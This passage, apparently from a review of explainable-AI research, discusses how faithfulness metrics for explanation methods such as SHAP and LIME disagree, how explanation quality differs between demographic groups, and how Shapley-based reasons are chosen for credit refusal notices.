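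Tomsett and colleagues also measured, for each method, how strongly the scores from two metrics correlated across images. Between the single-pixel metric and the most-important-first metric, the correlations ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. Between the two orders of deletion, they ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A high score is good in one order and bad in the other, so if the correlations use the raw scores, as the definitions suggest, SHAP's explanations tended to do well on one test where they did badly on the other. A likely reason is that some images easily lose their label whichever pixels are deleted first, so the scores depend partly on the image rather than the explanation.

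These results all come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Settings that change the result on tabular data

Faithfulness metrics for tabular data also require a choice of settings. After their experiments with transparent models, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers that evaluate explanations without human participants. Their review, *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, reports that the results of perturbation tests often change with the size and type of the perturbation, so a result may reflect the test rather than the explanation. They base this on two earlier studies, one on sewer overflows and one on ship movements, and ran no new experiment.

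In their review, Velmurugan and colleagues found three ways to check whether an explanation identifies the features a model uses, each with a practical problem. Comparison with a transparent model does not help someone whose model is opaque. Comparison with exact Shapley values assumes that those values are the right answer, and computing them is often too slow. Perturbation is the most practical, but its results depend on the settings chosen. The reviewers conclude that it may not be possible to evaluate this kind of correctness in real-world settings. They also found that researchers use "fidelity" for both internal and external fidelity, so two papers that report fidelity may have measured different things.

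Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) show in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* that a metric's settings can change which explanation ranks best. They tested prediction gap on important features (PGI), which adds noise to the k highest-ranked features and measures how far the prediction moves. They used it to compare Integrated Gradients explanations of a neural network that detects spam, changing only the baseline. The best baseline was a set of emails from the opposite class for k up to 11, a sample of the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for k above 41. The theory behind the metric does not determine which k to use. With Gaussian noise, random attributions ranked above those that used the median baseline at one value of k. Drawing the noise from the data instead changed the order of the baselines.

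Studies that report PGI may also use different amounts of noise. Barr and colleagues changed each yes-or-no feature with a probability of 30 per cent, whereas the default in Agarwal and colleagues' OpenXAI benchmark is 3 per cent.

Fidelity scores can also depend on how many features the test removes. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), LIME scored 0.984 and SHAP 0.839 on a neural network when the test removed three features. With 82 removed, they scored 0.734 and 0.735. On an XGBoost model, both methods scored about 0.62 however many features the test removed. The fidelity score seems to be high when the prediction stays the same after the removal. If so, LIME's 0.984 means that removing its top three features hardly changed the network's prediction, which would count as a failure under comprehensiveness.

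### Testing a metric with explanations of known quality

Researchers can test a metric on pairs of explanations when they already know which one is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan et al., 2022) defines a metric's "diagnosticity" as the probability that it ranks the more faithful explanation above the other. In practice, the study uses random explanations as the less faithful ones. This is an easy test, and passing it does not show whether a metric can choose between two serious candidates.

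Barr and colleagues controlled the quality of the explanations more finely. They trained a logistic regression on synthetic data and took each feature's coefficient times its value as the true explanation. They then shuffled the explanations among a growing share of the rows, which should steadily worsen the score on a valid metric. Of the three metrics they tested, only the one that removes features in order of importance behaved this way. PGI moved up and down, and the third metric, which compares the overall shape of different sets of explanations, barely changed until half the rows had been shuffled.

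PGI probably measured sensitivity properly and failed because the test's correct answers were contributions. When the noise is small, PGI measures sensitivity, and a logistic regression is most sensitive to the features with the largest coefficients, which are the same for every row. An explanation from another row includes features with large coefficients about as often as the right one does, so shuffling the explanations should make little difference.

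### One quantity measured badly, or several measured well

Metrics disagree in many settings, including language models' written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that two metrics gave opposite verdicts on about 48 per cent of common-sense questions. The metrics may all be poor measures of a single quantity, in which case researchers should look for a better one or average several so that their errors partly cancel. They may instead be good measures of different quantities. An average would then mix those quantities, and users should choose the metric that measures the one they care about. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several metrics and report where they disagree, which is sensible in either case, provided that researchers also report each metric's score separately.

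Faithfulness metrics disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because of measurement error. In the four-feature model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are exact and still conflict, so better measurement could not reconcile them. PGI also seems to have failed Barr and colleagues' test because it measures something different from what the test checks. But when the colour used to replace pixels changes which method ranks first, that is measurement error, because nobody who asks which pixels matter wants to know how the network responds to grey specks as opposed to coloured ones. It is also measurement error when a random rectangle beats random pixels under ROAR.

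An experiment could show whether faithfulness metrics disagree because they measure different things well or because they measure one thing badly. Researchers could test both whether the named features are enough to produce the prediction and whether the prediction depends on them, using several kinds of replacement for each test, such as grey pixels, blurred pixels and realistic substitutes. If the metrics measure different things well, the ranking of explanation methods should stay the same when only the replacement changes, though it may differ between the two tests. If they measure one thing badly, the ranking should change with the replacement.

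Existing studies cover only part of this design. Klein and colleagues found that metrics with similar formulas, such as those that delete or restore pixels step by step, tend to rank methods alike. But these metrics share both a question and a procedure, so either could explain their agreement. Tomsett and colleagues came closer by combining two orders of deletion with two kinds of replacement colour. Changing the colour changed the ranking when they deleted the most important pixels first, but not when they deleted the least important first. In the second case, however, the edge detector was among the top-ranked methods. Consistency across procedures is therefore not enough, and the experiment would also need a transparent model for which researchers know the correct answer to each question.

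## Evidence from use: conflicting explanations and gaps between groups of people

People who use explanation methods at work rarely have a known correct explanation to compare the results with. When two methods explain the same prediction differently, users have to decide which one to believe. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies how often this happens and what people do about it.

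### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, mostly in technology and finance, who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the raw values from different methods could not be compared. They instead checked whether the methods agreed on the top features, their signs and their order. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

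The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match on both. The other two measures compare the order of any chosen set of features. Suppose one explanation lists age (+), prior offences (+) and sex (−), and another lists prior offences (+), age (−) and sex (−). Their feature agreement is 1, their sign agreement is 2/3, and their rank agreement is 1/3.

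They then compared six methods on two tabular datasets (COMPAS and German Credit), news articles and photographs. On COMPAS, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but neither pair agreed with the other. Han and colleagues traced this split to the methods' neighbourhoods. On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001. Random sampling probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilise.

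The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because two random rankings of d features have an expected rank agreement of 1/d, which is 0.14 for seven features and 0.05 for 20. On the same data, disagreement for a neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different mistakes. That is possible, but exact explanations from different methods can also diverge on a curved function, so more disagreement does not necessarily mean more error.

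The researchers then surveyed 25 people online, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each person saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network trained on COMPAS and was asked to choose between the explanations in each pair. In 68 per cent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to cover different levels of agreement, so this figure is not an estimate of how often methods conflict in practice. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time and Gradient × Input 7 per cent.

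The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33 per cent), that its explanation matched the participant's intuition (32 per cent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). None is direct evidence about the network. Matching intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, and could favour one that hid the network's reliance on race.

The survey also asked about participants' own work, and 14 of the 19 who answered (74 per cent) had encountered conflicting explanations. Seven of those 14 used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity or a similar property. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent relied on arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore describes 12 people. The 74 per cent is a rough check on the 84 per cent from the interviews, though both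 samples are small.

The study shows that practitioners see different explanations depending on the method used, and that many have no sound way to choose between methods. It cannot show which explanation was right, because nobody knew how the COMPAS network used its features. It also did not measure whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some people

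An explanation method may also work better on a model's predictions for some groups of people than for others. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant information such as the name of the hospital. If explanations show this for men but point to fever and heart rate for women, doctors will distrust the model's predictions for men and wrongly accept those for women.

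To look for such gaps, they trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each of three datasets. They compared men with women in German Credit and in data on students' performance, and racial groups in COMPAS. The explanation methods were LIME, SHAP, MAPLE, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For each method, they calculated the average quality of explanations in each group, repeated this on five random splits of the data, and tested whether the groups differed.

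They measured fidelity in two ways. The first, which works only for logistic regression, is the overlap between an explanation's top five features and the five features with the largest coefficients. The second is how much the prediction changes after adding noise to every feature outside the top five. This change should be small if the explanation has found the important features. They also measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly (instability) and between repeated runs (inconsistency), and how many features receive a non-negligible score (sparsity).

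Dai and colleagues report significant gaps in 30 of 162 tests (18.5 per cent), where chance alone would produce about eight. The table is based on the p-values they printed, 31 of which are significant. Each cell covers 18 tests.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with coefficients | 2 | – |
| Prediction change after noise | 4 | 7 |
| Sparsity | 7 | 5 |
| Instability | 2 | 3 |
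| Inconsistency | 1 | 0 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that gaps between groups are more likely when the model is complex. Their results support this for the noise test, but across the four measures that apply to both models, the neural networks had 15 significant gaps and the logistic regressions had 14. The published share of tests with a gap ranged from 4 per cent for MAPLE to 33 per cent for Integrated Gradients, with LIME at 11 per cent and SHAP at 30 per cent.

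These scores can differ between groups even when the explanations are equally accurate for both. Both significant results for overlap with coefficients involved methods that report contributions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In the earlier model 2·x₁ + x₂, suppose the values are typically (3, 1) in one group and (0.5, 4) in the other. Relative to a baseline of zero, the contributions are (6, 1) and (1, 4). The feature with the largest coefficient, x₁, makes the largest contribution only in the first group, although the explanations are exactly right for everyone.

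The noise test has a similar problem. For logistic regression, the gradient ranks the features in the same order for every person, so the ranking cannot have caused the significant gap the test found between men and women in the German Credit data. A more likely cause is that one group's predictions were closer to 50 per cent, where the same noise changes the model's output more. Dai and colleagues do not settle what causes the gaps.

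Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied the same question at the same time, using four explanation methods and data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending. They measured external fidelity, which is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7 per cent and was up to 21 per cent below the average for disadvantaged groups.

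They also proved that such errors can hide unfairness in the model. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and its surrogate approves 55 and 45 per cent. The surrogate's average error is −5 points for men and +5 for women, so an auditor who looked only at the surrogate would see a gap of 10 points instead of 20. Giving the groups equal weight when training the surrogate, or using other robust training methods, reduced the gaps in fidelity but did not remove them.

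Balagopalan and colleagues identify one cause of the gaps between groups: other features in the data can carry information about group membership even when the surrogate isn't given it directly. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) investigates four more: small samples, missing variables, changes in the features between training and test data, and changes in how the features relate to the outcome.

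### Gender gaps in explanations of language models

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended these tests to text. They used five language models with 14 to 355 million parameters (TinyBERT, BERT, FairBERTa, GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large) and six explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. Four of their seven metrics concern faithfulness: sufficiency, comprehensiveness, and a "soft" version of each, which partly masks words in proportion to their scores instead of deleting them.

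Two of the four datasets come from GECO, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes him to a hospital". The model classifies the gender of each sentence. In the third dataset, it classifies whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. The fourth is COMPAS written out as text.

Of 5,040 runs, 72.4 per cent had a significant gap in scores between male and female inputs. In 54.8 per cent of runs, the gap was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. A gap of 0.2 is small. If the scores are normally distributed, a random input from the group with the higher average outscores one from the other group about 56 per cent of the time. Depending on the method, 49 to 60 per cent of runs had a gap at least this large. LIME had few gaps in Dai and colleagues' tests, but here it had them in 57 per cent of runs, close to SHAP's 59 per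 cent. The two studies' results therefore differ on which methods are most even across groups.

The gaps were most common on GECO, where the model's task is to predict gender. When Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, more than 80 per cent of runs still showed a significant gap. Since GECO's male and female texts differ only in their gendered words, they conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the gaps.

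The model may still treat the two genders differently, however, even though the data are balanced. Suppose a classifier answers "female" if it finds a feminine word and "male" otherwise. It labels every sentence correctly. Deleting "she" and "her" changes its answer, so an explanation that names those words gets a high comprehensiveness score. Deleting words from a male sentence never changes the answer, so no explanation of that sentence can score above zero. The metric would show a large gender gap even if every explanation were perfect. One of Dhaini and colleagues' results fits this account. For a given model, the different methods' faithfulness gaps often favoured the same gender, which the researchers attribute to the model.

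COMPAS is closer to a real use, and 63 per cent of runs on it still had a significant gap in ordinary sufficiency or comprehensiveness. RoBERTa-large had fewer gaps on COMPAS than the smaller models, and the researchers suggest that larger models may help. But its true positive rate was 0 and its true negative rate was 1, so it apparently gave everyone the same label, which leaves little for any method to explain.

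Later work has turned to other kinds of explanation quality. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for differences between demographic groups in the explanations that language models write, using what it describes as a proxy for faithfulness. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) proposes a way to reduce gaps between groups during training, but it measures agreement with human explanations, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness.

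### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice. The notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal or disclose the applicant's right to ask for them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* uses these notices to examine how far the law determines what a faithful explanation is.

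The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice may name only factors the system scored and may not leave out a principal reason. The regulator said in 2022 that these duties apply in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the notice requirements remain in force.

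Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a procedure for choosing the reasons to give a refused applicant. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and divides the difference in score among the factors. The score is the log odds of default, so a higher score means a higher risk. The researchers worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent.

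Suppose the score is 3 for an applicant with high card balances and a short credit history. It would be 1 with only the high balances, 0 with only the short history, and −1 for the reference, which has neither. High balances add 3 − 0 = 3 when the history is short and 1 − (−1) = 2 when it is long, for an average of 2.5. A short history adds 2 when balances are high and 1 when they are low, for an average of 1.5. The two averages add up to 4, the full difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, and balances would come first in the notice. This is the Shapley rule, with the values of missing features taken from the reference, and it works for any number of factors. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for this task because a linear model fitted near the applicant may be inaccurate at a distant reference.

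The law leaves the choice of reference partly open. Nair and colleagues allow several references, including the median of each feature and the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, and illustrate their method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short. One of the two example methods in the commentary supports their view, since it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But the other uses all applicants for comparison, and the commentary does not require either method.

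Even comparing an applicant with others who narrowly passed may not settle the main reason for a worse score. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the missed payments contributed most to the worse score. When they compared the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27 per cent of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. The model and the applicant's record were the same in both cases.

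The law also does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments raise it by 3 and credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in score if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
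| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. One purpose of these notices is to help people find errors and improve their applications, so these omissions are a weakness of the procedure.

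Ranking the factors by the last column would not always work either. If two bad factors can each trigger the same penalty, both would score zero, as with the bird's beak and wings, and the notice could omit the penalty that led to the refusal.
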